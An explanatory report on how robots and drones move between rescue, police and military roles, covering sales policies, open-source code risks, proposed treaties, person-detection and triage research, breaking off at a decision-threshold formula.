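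The Vision 60 weighs 105 pounds and can carry 22 pounds of extra equipment. In his 2023 testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Kenneally, who had succeeded Parikh, said the robot was guarding the perimeter at eight US Air Force bases. He said a similar patrol on the southern border could use one sensor to detect drugs and a thermal camera to find migrants in danger of dying from heat. The robot would be doing police and rescue work on the same patrol, and the migrants it found might well be arrested afterwards.

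Other companies and the US Army have put weapons on the robot. In October 2021 a Ghost robot appeared at an army conference in Washington with a rifle in a pod on its back, as Popular Science reported in *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog*. SWORD Defense Systems, which made the gun, also restricts sales by type of buyer. Its president told Fortune (2023) that the armed robot was for sale only to military clients and was "many, many years" from reaching the police, if it ever did, although police agencies had approached him about armed robots.

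The US Army tested a Vision 60 armed with a rifle in Saudi Arabia in September 2024. The rifle was mounted on a rotating turret that uses AI to help it aim, and it fired at several stationary ground targets, according to *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024), a report by Military.com. The army had tried what appears to be the same turret at Fort Drum, New York, the month before. An army spokesman had earlier told the site that such experiments don't necessarily lead to programmes or purchases.

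In January of the same year, an earthquake struck Japan's Noto peninsula. Ghost says the Japanese Self-Defense Forces used its robots there to scout evacuation routes and help relocate the residents most at risk. It also says Canadian Nuclear Laboratories fitted one with a sensor to map radiation, which kept people out of danger. Ghost does not say how many robots went to Noto or how many residents they helped. Even so, its accounts show the model in both rescue work and armed trials within nine months, with different owners and equipment.

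Police have found uses for the robots that nobody planned. In August 2025, Pennsylvania State Police were trying to enter a house in Wilkes-Barre where an armed suspect was holding out. They drove a Vision 60 around the building and rammed it into the back door, and the distraction helped officers get in safely, Kenneally told Steinberg (2026) for *Philly's Robot Dogs Are Here. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*. Supporters of Ghost's approach argue that the company could hardly have listed this use in a contract, so such decisions should be left to officers on the spot. A critic would reply that nobody had considered in advance whether police should use a 105-pound robot this way, and that the next house might have children behind the door.

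Military customers have improved the Vision 60. According to Janes, feedback from the US Army, Marine Corps and Air Force led Ghost to develop a mechanical arm for opening doors and disposing of explosives. Fire crews could also use an arm that opens doors. But military sales have not made the robot cheap. It costs around $160,000, well above a Spot and about a hundred times the starting price of Unitree's Go2. Ghost says it has shipped more than 1,000 robots, but that is too few for savings on the scale Auterion can offer.

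Ghost and Boston Dynamics agree more about legislation than their sales policies suggest. When they settled a patent lawsuit in January 2025, both companies used *Patent Dispute Resolved as Both Companies Explore Future Collaboration* (2025) to call for standards that would prevent misuse. They still disagree about what a company should do until those standards exist.

### When governments send military drones to help rescuers

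Few rescue services could justify buying an aircraft that can fly for hours at high altitude just in case a disaster happens. An army already has such aircraft for other reasons. If they can change roles safely, the public gets a rescue capability at little extra cost.

In July 2021, record rain flooded the Chinese province of Henan and cut off phone service in the town of Mihe. A Wing Loong-2H, one of a family of drones best known for reconnaissance and strikes, flew about 1,200 kilometres to the area and acted as an airborne phone mast. It connected 2,572 users in total and up to 648 at once, according to figures from its state-owned manufacturer, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), reported in the Global Times article *Chinese drones provide lifeline network services for flood-stranded residents* (2021). It also surveyed the ground by radar.

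Analysts told the newspaper that the drone's strike design made it suitable for relaying phone signals. It can stay above an area for a long time because it has to wait for targets, and a phone relay also has to stay in place. Military commentator Song Zhongping said the aircraft could serve civilian purposes once it carried communications or survey equipment "instead of weapons". AVIC made the same case after the floods, as Zhao (2021) reported in *Wing Loong drones used in disaster relief, weather study*, and Chinese internet users nicknamed the aircraft the "magic drone".

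The drone next went to a heart hospital in Zhengzhou that had lost power, water and communications with 65 critically ill patients inside. Staff moved 34 by helicopter and the others by boat and ambulance. None died on the way, and 59 later went home. The hospital's doctors wrote in a letter that the drone played an extremely important part in the evacuation (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022, *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Interhospital Transport of Critically Ill Cardiovascular Patients*).

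The timing suggests that the drone played a smaller part. The evacuation began at 2pm on 21 July and ended at 7.30pm the next day. Global Times reported that the drone took off for the hospital around noon on the second day, and its earlier flight over a similar route had taken four and a half hours. Unless the first day's flight also covered the hospital, the drone probably provided a signal for only the last few hours. That would still have helped waiting patients and their families.

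Huang's *China uses drone to restore phone coverage, assess damage after floods* describes the 2H as a specialist emergency aircraft, which operators had tested in an exercise the previous October. AVIC supplied it for China's Ministry of Emergency Management, so it was not an armed drone on loan. The Henan flights therefore support the claim that one design can serve several roles, but they provide little evidence on whether one aircraft should. Using a separate aircraft under a civilian ministry is a fairly strong role boundary.

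Turkey's Akinci comes closer to a real loan. It is a combat drone that the Turkish armed forces have flown since 2021 and can reach 40,000 feet, according to Al-Monitor (2024). On 19 May 2024 a helicopter carrying Iran's president, Ebrahim Raisi, crashed in foggy mountains in north-west Iran. At 8pm Turkey's foreign ministry passed on an Iranian request for a search and rescue helicopter with night vision. At 10.20pm the Turkish presidential office approved sending a drone. Iran accepted, and the Akinci took off at 11.30pm. *Turkish Akinci drone located helicopter wreckage of Iranian president* (2024), a Turkish state news agency account republished by the drone's manufacturer, gives this timeline. Turkey's defence minister said the drone was unarmed, Medya News reported.

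A military drone entered a neighbouring country's airspace to look for survivors and was back over Turkey by 6.45am. Two governments set the boundary by giving permission, and people who trust the chain of command can point to the flight as a success.

Turkish and Iranian accounts differ on whether the Akinci found the wreck. By the Turkish account, it spotted the wreckage at 2.36am and sent the coordinates to Iran. Iran's military said two days later that the drone had failed to locate the site accurately because it lacked equipment to see below the cloud. The military said Iranian ground teams and drones recalled from the Indian Ocean had found the site on the Monday morning. The state news agency IRNA added that the Turkish coordinates were seven kilometres off, according to *Iran's Armed Forces downplay role of Turkish drone* (2024), a Reuters report published by The Star. In fog and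 mountains, an error of that size could delay a party on foot by several hours.

Turkey repeated its claim the next day. In Breaking Defense's *What a Turkish drone in the Raisi crash crisis reveals* (2024), Can Kasapoglu, a Turkish defence expert at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, considered Iran's denial a face-saving manoeuvre. He may be right, since Iran had publicly asked a rival drone exporter for help. But both countries want to sell drones, so neither government is a neutral witness. A rescue flight that millions of people follow online also advertises the combat drone used. Turkish officials listed Turkey's progress in drone technology among the "points of pride" from the search, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye emphasizes drone's key role in finding Raisi's crash site* (2024). Saudi Arabia had agreed to buy the same model the previous July, in what was then Turkey's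 largest defence sale.

### What happens after the sale

The main objection to this approach is that a rule about the buyer does not control what the buyer does later, or who owns the robot next. An elected government can lose an election to people with fewer scruples, sell its old equipment or give it to an ally. Auterion's ethics code contains nothing about resale. In a debate recorded on openparliament.ca, a speaker in the Canadian Parliament asked what obligations a drone company has if it sells to Turkey and Turkey then joins the war in Nagorno-Karabakh, and whether the company should walk away or warn its own government.

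Ghost replies that public law already governs these questions. The US State Department controls which countries and customers may have advanced American technology, and Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets limits and assigns responsibility for remotely operated and semi-autonomous weapons. Prosecutors can enforce export law but not a company's own ethics code. Supporters can also point out that the makers' approach has the same weakness, since Unitree signed the open letter and then said it couldn't control its buyers.

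The reply works best for the US military. Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon but not a sheriff's department or a foreign army, so the Wilkes-Barre police could use a robot to ram a door without consulting the directive. Export rules control who receives a robot more closely than how a lawful owner uses it at home. The argument also depends on voters being able to remove their government. China's army is a lawful user under Chinese law, and a Chinese company could defend sales to it with Ghost's argument, except for the part about elections.

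Makers could keep some control after the sale, as Boston Dynamics does by reserving the right to disable a Spot. But an army would be reluctant to take a robot into combat if a foreign company could switch it off, and an enemy might learn to do the same. This is a serious reason for Ghost and Auterion not to reserve that right with military customers, though it does not apply to police forces or fire services.

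The Canadian speaker also suggested that companies should warn their government when something goes wrong. That would fit Ghost's principles better, because officials would still make the decision, but it would require the company to know what its customers do with the robots.

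## The case for limits in design, publication and law

Sales contracts and officers' judgment take effect only after engineers have decided what a robot can recognise, what it records and whether strangers may copy its code. Some people who trust neither makers' pledges nor users' judgment want limits before anyone releases or buys a system. Among them, some researchers would rather change how roboticists work than see governments legislate, while the Red Cross and human rights organisations want a treaty.

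### Why open code is a risk

In January 2026 Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin, a programme director at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, discussed the sharing of papers, code and hardware designs, a practice roboticists are proud of. Sharing lets people build on others' work, whether they want a drone to find its way through a building or want to attack the people inside. Armed groups such as Islamic State have used commercial drones and open-source software for almost a decade. ROS, whose maintainers signed the 2022 letter, now has a military version called ROS-M.

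The comparison with nuclear and biological research is the strongest part of the case for limits. Only a few well-resourced organisations can build a nuclear or biological weapon, yet strict rules govern who may do such research and what they may publish. bioRxiv and medRxiv, where biologists and medical researchers post early papers, screen submissions for dangerous material. By contrast, any motivated person can build a small mobile weapon from open designs and ordinary parts, but robotics has no specific regulation and little guidance. Most technical universities do not teach their students about the problem.

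Attackers can also exploit flaws in shared code to take over other people's robots, including a rescue team's. Most ROS users admit they invest too little in security. Righetti and Boulanin expect the risk of misuse to grow as developers release large pre-trained models that work with many kinds of robot and sensor. These models need less engineering to adapt to any purpose, which makes them increasingly "misuse-ready".

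### Scoring a project before release

Righetti and Boulanin want roboticists to estimate the danger of a project before they publish it. The likelihood of misuse depends partly on how finished the work is and how much skill a stranger would need to reuse it. A theoretical paper takes far more work to reuse than a tested, documented software package. Severity depends on whom the misuse would hurt, how widely and how often. A common tool, the risk matrix, scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the scores.

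The paper doesn't score any projects with its matrix, but it compares two whose scores are easy to estimate. Someone could hurt a patient with an open-source surgical robot, but few attackers would choose one, so it might get 1 for likelihood and 2 for severity, which multiply to a low score of 2. Drone flight-control software plausibly gets 3 for likelihood, since Ukrainian manufacturers already build attack drones on Betaflight, and 3 for severity, because a drone can cause harm at long range and a factory can make thousands. That gives 9, the highest possible score, for which the paper advises reducing the risk drastically or avoiding it altogether.

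Following that advice literally could have prevented the online release of PX4, and with it the development of many search drones. The matrix does not account for benefits. Righetti and Boulanin tell assessors to weigh those separately, in a discussion with people who hold different views, and they admit that the result is partly subjective. The scoring bands are also inconsistent. A theoretical paper on drone swarms might get 1 for likelihood and 3 for severity, for a total of 3, which counts as medium in the matrix but low in the key beneath it, and a laboratory head who wants to publish will probably use the lower rating.

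A high score does not have to lead to secrecy, because there are many options between fully open and fully closed release. Researchers can leave the most dangerous details out of a paper or publish a less capable version of a program. They can also release it in stages and watch for misuse, as OpenAI did with its language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Under controlled access, they share the work only with people who identify themselves and accept conditions. They can also add technical safeguards, such as geofencing, or a licence that forbids certain uses.

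The four changes Righetti and Boulanin propose include teaching dual-use risk inside core robotics courses, because students tend to see a separate ethics class as unrelated to engineering. They also want funders, journals and conferences to reward researchers who assess risks. Consensus on mandatory assessment may be hard to reach, so they suggest prizes as an easy first step.

Their third proposal is gated release. Conferences and paper servers would screen submissions for serious risks, and developers would ask anyone requesting high-risk code to prove their identity and state how they will use it. Professional bodies could sort projects into low, medium, high and unacceptable risk, and someone would record actual misuse so that the categories are based on evidence.

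The last proposal is for roboticists to agree on red lines, uses that they will not support. Righetti and Boulanin consider the 2022 letter a very narrow attempt at this. An individual laboratory could begin by writing its own limits into a licence, which would give it grounds to refuse updates or sue. Such limits would work across borders, though the two concede that they might be too weak legally to hold offenders to account.

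They warn just as firmly that closing research indiscriminately would be "a very damaging response", because openness lets scientists check one another's results and has helped the field advance quickly. They also fear that laboratories, companies or governments could use gates as a pretext for secrecy. They want to act partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce clumsy laws, and they ask for a change of culture more than new regulation.

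### Labels that move between roles

Publishing rules do not help when a project plans several roles from the start, as the Dutch drone-swarm programme STEADFAST does. Anthony Longo of Tilburg University studies the programme's ethical and social aspects. His November 2026 report is a public version of one he wrote for the project's partners, and the views in it are his own.

Longo is at least as concerned about the labels in a drone's software as about whether someone could arm it, which is often the focus of discussion on dual use. A swarm flying over a flooded town might rank people by how vulnerable they look, perhaps because they are alone or not moving. Rescuers would start at the top of the list. Without any change to the code, border police could use the same ranking to decide which migrants to stop, and an attacker could use it to find the weakest targets. Longo gives similar examples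 with data and networks. A system for coordinating emergency teams can later help police manage crowds, and maps of flood damage can become useful to security agencies.

When a military reuses the labels that rescue software assigns, their errors carry over. In one experiment that Longo cites, software that estimated heart rates from drone footage was wrong by 14.3 beats per minute overall and failed on a third of the recordings. During a rescue, such a mistake could send a medic to the wrong casualty first. If a military unit used the same software to judge whether a soldier was too badly wounded to fight, a mistake could kill someone whom the laws of war protect.

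Longo wants designers to act early because organisations build routines around their choices. If a screen shows a single confidence score, an organisation will write its procedures around that score and train staff to approve decisions based on it. Its logs will record who approved each decision but not how uncertain the score was. If someone later objects to the design, changing it would require retraining staff as well as rewriting software.

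His remedy is purpose limitation, the principle that an organisation should use data only for the purpose it collected them for. He thinks engineers should build this into a system's architecture from the start, through its data structures, access rights and interfaces. For example, a search swarm could delete its footage when the search ends, or store people's locations where only the rescue service can read them.

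Longo turns the idea into questions for developers, buyers and emergency organisations. He asks which components differ between the civil and military versions, who defines labels such as "casualty" and "suspicious", and whether one system is meant to find both victims and enemy forces. He adds that "not decided yet" is often the most useful answer, because the project can still choose well. These questions would matter most during a purchase, when a fire service can refuse to sign until it gets an answer.

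But he recommends purpose limits only "where feasible" and lists how to secure them among his open research questions. He has seen the engineering up close, so his uncertainty is a reason to doubt claims that such limits are a finished solution.

Longo also thinks that the language of rescue can protect a system from criticism. Calling a drone "life-saving" may be accurate, but it gives the technology what he calls a "moral halo", so that someone who asks who keeps the footage seems to be objecting to the rescue itself. He cites Boucher's 2015 research on how promoters of civilian drones sometimes emphasised search and rescue to calm public worries about military links. The "magic drone" publicity after the Henan floods fits this description.

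A critic could use this idea to dismiss any rescue claim as advertising. Longo avoids this by accepting that drones bring real benefits, particularly where responders would otherwise be in danger. He asks whether the people under the drone, including those who object, could accept the reasons for using it, which is a higher standard than popularity.

### What the Red Cross and campaigners want from a treaty

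Campaigners for a treaty concentrate on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention once activated. The subject overlaps with rescue robots. In *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), the British charity Privacy International points out that these weapons are not a separate category of machine, because adding or upgrading software can make an existing weapon autonomous. A rule based on hardware would therefore miss the change.

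The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, proposes two tiers of limits in its paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). States would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale of use.

The ICRC made the proposal more precise in August 2026, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The ICRC wants to prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A weapon that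 learned to target a bus carrying soldiers in the morning could still attack it when it carries schoolchildren in the afternoon.

One reason for the ban on targeting people is that a machine would struggle to recognize who has stopped fighting. The ICRC argues that the signs of being wounded or surrendering depend heavily on context and can change in moments. The working paper gives two more reasons, both related to role boundaries. If armies develop such weapons, police may start to use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Experience with other weapons also suggests that governments and armed groups will acquire and modify them.

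Human rights groups want the treaty to cover policing explicitly. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, proposes rules on development, production and use that would apply in peacetime as well as in war. Police officers have to judge whether force is necessary and try to calm people down. A frightened person might behave oddly in front of a machine, which could mistake this for a threat. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine will ever read people as well as a human does, though many forecasts of this kind about AI have proved wrong. It also objects that a machine cannot respect the value of the life it takes, and better sensors would not remove that objection.

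Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations that Human Rights Watch helped to found, asks for much the same. It wants to ban systems that humans cannot meaningfully control and all systems that use sensors to target people, and to regulate the design, development and use of the rest. Lately it has also looked at earlier stages, and its *Annual Report 2025* describes a "pipeline of harm" that begins when someone collects personal data without informed consent.

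Privacy International, which makes the most specific demand on data, asks states to stop anyone from repurposing civilian data, particularly from social media and commercial sources, for military targeting without clear and lawful safeguards. It notes that data protection laws often exempt national security and defence, so limits on how data may be used can lapse when a rescue organisation's data reach an army. Its proposed rule could also apply to companies such as Auterion, whose terms allow it to train AI on de-identified customer data.

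These demands would affect rescue robots less than their breadth suggests. A search drone that turns its camera towards a person reacts to that person's presence but applies no force, so the ICRC's prohibition would not cover it. The prohibition would apply where software connects a person detector to a weapon, and no search team needs that connection. It would also not cover an FPV drone that a soldier steers all the way to its target, or the robot with flash-bangs that Boston Dynamics nearly sold for police use, because neither has that connection.

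Human Rights Watch would go further in war. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), it asks for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. This would cover an unarmed scouting drone whose detector chose targets for someone else's weapon. Human Rights Watch does not propose a rule for the shared software itself, and calls the control of technology with civilian and military uses "a complex regulatory question".

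The ICRC's favourite precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before armies used them widely. It is a good precedent for stopping a particular weapon early, but it fits person detectors less well, because rescuers use them every week and had no use for blinding lasers. The ICRC also says that autonomous weapons are already in use, so there is less time than there was with lasers. Governments have not agreed to limit design. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the UN expert group's final text in September 2026 dropped its references to design and development. Talks will now continue until 2028 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

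### Who would guard a gate on open code

Righetti and Boulanin base their model for gated release on synthetic gene companies, which commonly ask customers who they are and what they want the material for. A gene company makes and ships every order, so it can check each one. With code, however, the first approved user can give free copies to everyone else, and most open-source licences allow this.

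They say the gate would have to be a community effort and name the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society and euRobotics as professional bodies that could set the categories. Those bodies can reject a conference paper but cannot take code off the internet. The websites that host the code could remove a project, but users would still have their copies and could post them elsewhere.

The most useful software is also already public, and nobody can recall the copies of PX4, ArduPilot and Betaflight that people have downloaded. A project could put stricter license terms on future versions, but it might need the agreement of hundreds of past contributors, and anyone who disliked the new terms could keep developing the old version.

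Asking people why they want the code would catch few who lie, and it would catch those who disclose weapons research only if someone read their answers. North University of China mentioned weapons research in its purchase documents and still got its Unitree robots.

Limits on release are more likely to work for unpublished work that is expensive to reproduce, such as a large robot model or a carefully labelled dataset, because its developers can choose who receives it and when. Even then, a risk score will go out of date. Righetti and Boulanin base it partly on the expertise needed to misuse the work, and AI coding assistants are lowering that requirement.

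### What rescuers would lose

Rescuers would lose almost nothing if universities taught dual-use risk or if journals gave prizes for assessing it. They might even benefit, since students who have thought about misuse may also write safer software.

Removing functions from shared code would hurt search teams much more. The functions that worry arms-control specialists are often the ones search teams need: finding a person in the dark, flying without a satellite signal and dropping something accurately.

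Gated access would harm rescue work more slowly. Norwegian Red Cross volunteers would probably notice nothing at first, since they can buy finished drones. The restrictions would first affect the people who build the next generation of tools, such as the Bonn team or Pandey and colleagues. A well-known university could apply and wait for approval, but a volunteer programmer in a country with few recognised institutions might fail the identity check, even if local rescuers have nobody else to write software for them.

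Purpose limits would have drawbacks in rescue work too. Suppose a team searches a valley for a missing walker and finds signs that somebody killed her. If the system has deleted the search footage, or locked it so that only rescuers can open it, the police lose evidence that her family would want them to have. Designers could add an exception that needs a judge's approval, and most people would accept it. Other agencies would then ask for exceptions, and someone would have to decide which to refuse.

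## How much rescue and strike systems really share

Limits on robot code would hinder rescuers, and whether the limits are justified depends on how much of a rescue robot an attacker could use. This varies by layer of the system. Some parts work in either role unchanged. Others first need new training data or protection against jamming, and some settings that suit a rescue would be deadly in an attack.

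### Autopilots, ROS and walking

Rescue and strike drones share the autopilot more fully than any software layer above it. Lorenz Meier began the Pixhawk project as a student at ETH Zurich in 2008, hoping to make a small drone fly itself using computer vision. The project led to the PX4 autopilot software, the QGroundControl ground-station program and open designs for the circuit board that runs the autopilot. Several manufacturers now build Pixhawk boards, which can also run ArduPilot. A search team and the builder of an attack drone can buy the same board, install the same release and get the same steady flight without changing the code.

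ArduPilot's licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the source code. PX4's licence lets a company keep its changes secret, so a firm such as Auterion can sell closed strike software built on PX4's open code.

Betaflight, by contrast, descends from MultiWii, a hobby project that used the motion sensors from Nintendo's Wii game controller. Betaflight's developers tuned it for people who race drones or fly acrobatics by hand. Those pilots want a drone that responds instantly, as do soldiers steering FPV drones. Mountain rescuers want one that holds still in the wind and flies parallel lines without help, so few search teams have a reason to use Betaflight. Strike drones share this software mainly with hobbyists, so restricting it would hurt hobbyists most.

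The US Army could not rely on ROS without changes, because the original version had no built-in way to check which program had sent a message. This is a serious weakness in any robot and worse in one that an enemy wants to hijack. The army's vehicle engineers built ROS-M around the civilian framework, adding security checks and a registry where military developers can share packages. ROS 2, the current civilian version, offers encryption and authentication as options. Most of what the army needed would therefore also help a fire service.

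The military funded research on legged robots before the civilian product existed. In an August 2026 investigation for Reuters, Martina traced Unitree's designs to a programme that the US Army Research Laboratory funded from 2010 to 2020. In 2016 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, including Ghost's future chief executive Gavin Kenneally, replaced a walking robot's heavy central gearboxes with motors in its legs, so it could better sense the ground and respond. They built on work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded.

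The MIT laboratory presented the Mini Cheetah robot in 2019. Ben Katz, who helped develop it, had described its motors in his master's thesis some months earlier, and within six months he found Chinese companies making copies that anyone could order from AliExpress. He told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched Mini Cheetah's "to the millimeter". Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, had cited both the MIT work and Kenneally's paper in his 2016 thesis, where he listed defence, security, family and education among possible uses.

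Unitree says it developed its motors and controllers independently. Kenneally competes with Unitree, so his account should be treated with some caution, but Katz has no robot to sell and Wang's thesis is on record. Martina found nothing underhanded in this, because the army's researchers had published their findings openly to speed up progress in the field. João Ramos, who worked at the MIT laboratory at the time, said Unitree copied Mini Cheetah's shape and structure but did the engineering for mass production itself. Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025.

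The walking technology then returned to military use, when US Marines fitted a rocket launcher to a Go1 and Chinese state television showed a modified B1, another Unitree model, firing a rifle. The Go2 would count as a military product if robots were classified by where their technology came from, but as a civilian one if they were classified by the maker's stated purpose. Even knowing how this had turned out, none of the American researchers who spoke to Martina wanted such work kept secret, and they wanted help to commercialise it faster.

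### How well drones find people

Anyone can download a network that detects people in photographs, but getting it to work over unfamiliar ground is much harder. Venkat and Anjali (2026), of the Alabama company Numberz.ai, found this when they tested detectors for search drones (*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*). Their main data came from HERIDAL, a public collection of aerial photographs from mountain search exercises. After removing duplicates, they had 1,582 pictures of 15 places, with 3,091 people in them.

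They trained YOLO11n, a small standard detector, on some of the places and tested it on others. They set its confidence threshold, the score above which it reports a person, to give one false alarm for every two pictures at a place reserved for tuning. At the test places, it found 45 percent of the people and raised 0.87 false alarms per picture, 1.7 times the target. In an earlier run, the false alarm rate reached 3.4 times the target.

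Sending the drone's 16 best guesses to a larger network on the ground raised the share of people found to 54 percent. At two pictures a second, the combined system would still produce about 77 false detections per drone each minute, though one rock can account for many of them.

Published scores can overstate how well detectors work. In the copy of HERIDAL that Venkat and Anjali downloaded, 66 of the 103 test pictures were identical to pictures in the training set, so a network could score well by memorizing them. On a separate set of thermal images, their own small detector found 33 percent of people under the published split between training and test data, and 12 percent when they tested it on recordings it had never seen.

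They also flew a drone over a trail. From 117 metres, the retrained YOLO11n placed a walker in red on pale gravel among its 16 highest-ranked detections in up to 92 percent of sampled frames. For a person in ordinary clothes who kept still, whether lying in the open, sitting by a tree or half under branches, the figure never exceeded 7.5 percent at 60 metres or higher. A bright vest raised it a great deal at 60 and 90 metres. The flights covered one site on two days, so the exact percentages will not hold elsewhere, but the weak results for still people matter for rescue because an injured walker is likely to be lying still.

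Results from actual searches support this. Venkat and Anjali report that Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy tested a detector that had found 84 percent of the people in HERIDAL on 18,759 frames from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a missing hiker. It gave no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people. Different software, which flags anything unusual, was right less than 3.5 percent of the time on pictures from a police search over forest. The best result came from a slower method, in which a thermal drone flew at walking pace about 35 metres up and merged many images to see through leaves. It found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert.

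Bad light and weather make detection worse. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three differently designed detectors on HERIDAL and on SARD, a set of drone images in which actors play lost or injured people. In clear daylight the detectors found 75 to 79 percent of people in HERIDAL and 88 to 89 percent in SARD. Venkat and Anjali reported much lower figures, probably in part because they tested only on places that were new to the software.

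Vinaykumar and Kamasani, of Flower Mound High School in Texas, then altered the pictures to simulate disasters. Heavy smoke cut the share of people found in HERIDAL to between 15 and 41 percent, and dust cut it to 10 percent or less. When they reduced the light to about a twentieth, roughly that of a dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody in either collection. On 300 real night photographs, one of the detectors found 2 of 759 people. Those photographs showed city scenes unlike anything in its training, so darkness explains only some of that failure. Retraining on darkened pictures raised its score on the simulated dusk from zero to 19 percent, but it still found only four people in the real photographs.

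Operators can't see these failures on their screens, because the picture looks the same whether a valley is empty or the detector has missed the people in it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest measuring the light during the flight and telling operators when the software cannot be trusted. They also recommend thermal cameras for night searches.

A rescue detector would work poorly for an army. It fails in cases such as a motionless person in earth colours or anyone at dusk, which are ordinary conditions for a scout looking for soldiers, who hide on purpose. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on battlefield data and have to keep updating them as the enemy changes how it hides. Rescue and strike systems can share a network design, but mostly not the training images that make it useful. Better rescue software could change this, because teaching a drone to find an unconscious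 hiker in a brown jacket also makes it better at finding a soldier in camouflage.

### Sensing injuries and finding mines

After finding people, rescue teams and army medics both have to decide whom to treat first. DARPA ran a three-year competition, the Triage Challenge, for robots that assess casualties without touching them. The two scenarios in 2025 were called "C130 Attack" and "Night Ambush" in DARPA's *systems competition* results, and the University of Maryland's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again* describes them as a daytime air crash and a night-time convoy assault. The university's team, RoboScout, came second with 630 points to the winner's 728. DARPA deducted points for wrong reports.

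For the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge, the organisers simulated a tornado hitting an open-air market and leaving 54 casualties, some in collapsed buildings and cars. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, reported that RoboScout won the $1.5 million prize with three Spot robots and drones it had built itself. A military agency had thus paid for one line of robots and tested them in an ambush scenario one year and a civilian disaster scenario the next.

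These robots still assess injuries unreliably. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) reports the first-year competition results of a Carnegie Mellon University team that also used Spot-type robots and drones. Separate programs, each running as a ROS 2 node, looked for bleeding, wounds, breathing trouble and signs of alertness. Across 20 casualties, played by volunteers and realistic dummies, they got only 14 percent of the required assessments right, mostly because they often gave no answer.

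The team then added a Bayesian network, a diagram of which conditions make others more likely, and based its probabilities on interviews with three emergency medicine experts. If a camera detects an amputated leg, for instance, the network raises the probability of severe bleeding to between 80 and 95 percent, even when no program has detected blood. The share of correct assessments rose to 53 percent.

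Much of that gain comes from informed guessing. The robots alone never reported whether a casualty had a head injury, yet the combined system classified 15 of the 20 heads correctly. Such guessing is reasonable when a medic needs a starting point, but it makes the system depend on its experts' assumptions about a typical casualty, and a collapsed market causes different injuries from an ambush.

Heart rate and breathing are harder to sense at a distance. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes another entry in the competition. Its team could not use a camera method at night because the method needs ten seconds of well-lit video. They switched to radar, which gave promising results only while the casualty kept still.

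*ATRACT* (2026), a triage system for wounded soldiers, combines drone images with readings from sensors that the soldiers wear. An army can issue such sensors before a battle, but rescuers cannot fit them to civilians before a tornado. Casualty sensing still moves easily between civilian rescue and military medicine, with some changes to the sensors and medical assumptions. It has no obvious purpose in a strike, although Longo has warned what could happen if a unit used it to judge whether an enemy soldier could still fight.

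Software that finds mines has moved from humanitarian work towards armies. Safe Pro Group, an American company, developed a program that detects mines and unexploded munitions in drone photographs. Deminers in Ukraine have used it, and the company has since offered it to the US Army. Humanitarian deminers have to clear every mine from a field before a farmer returns, while troops crossing a minefield under fire may need only one safe lane, quickly, and will accept some risk. Both can use the same pictures and network, but they would disagree about how many misses are tolerable.

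### The layers compared

The table sorts the layers by how much has to change when a robot moves between rescue and strike.

| Layer | How far the roles share it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot (PX4, ArduPilot, Pixhawk boards) | As it stands | The same releases fly search drones and armed drones |
| Manual FPV control (Betaflight) | As it stands, but with hobby flying more than rescue | Ukrainian makers of one-way attack drones use it widely |
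| Walking on legs | As it stands | Martina on Unitree; armed Go1 and B1 robots |
| Messages between programs (ROS) | After adaptation, mainly for security | ROS-M; Rusiecki and colleagues used ROS 2 for triage |
| Navigation without satellites | After adaptation | The Bonn drone and the Vector scout both navigate by camera, but the scout must also resist jamming |
| Detecting people from the air | After adaptation, with new training pictures | Still people in plain clothes defeat the detectors that Venkat and Anjali tested |
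| Finding mines | After adaptation, with a different tolerance for misses | Safe Pro Group's move from demining to the US Army |
| Sensing injuries | Specific to rescue and military medicine | DARPA's ambush and tornado scenarios |
| Recognising military equipment | Specific to scouting and strike | CSIS on Ukraine's labelled battlefield data |
| Confidence needed before acting | Specific to each role | The worked example that follows |

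### One detector, two thresholds

A detector gives each shape a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before anyone acts on it. Decision theory has a textbook rule for this. Let *p* be the probability that the shape is what the user is looking for. Acting on it costs something if it turns out to be a false alarm, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring it costs something if it was real, so the expected cost of ignoring it is *p* × the cost of a miss. Acting is the better choice when

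*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

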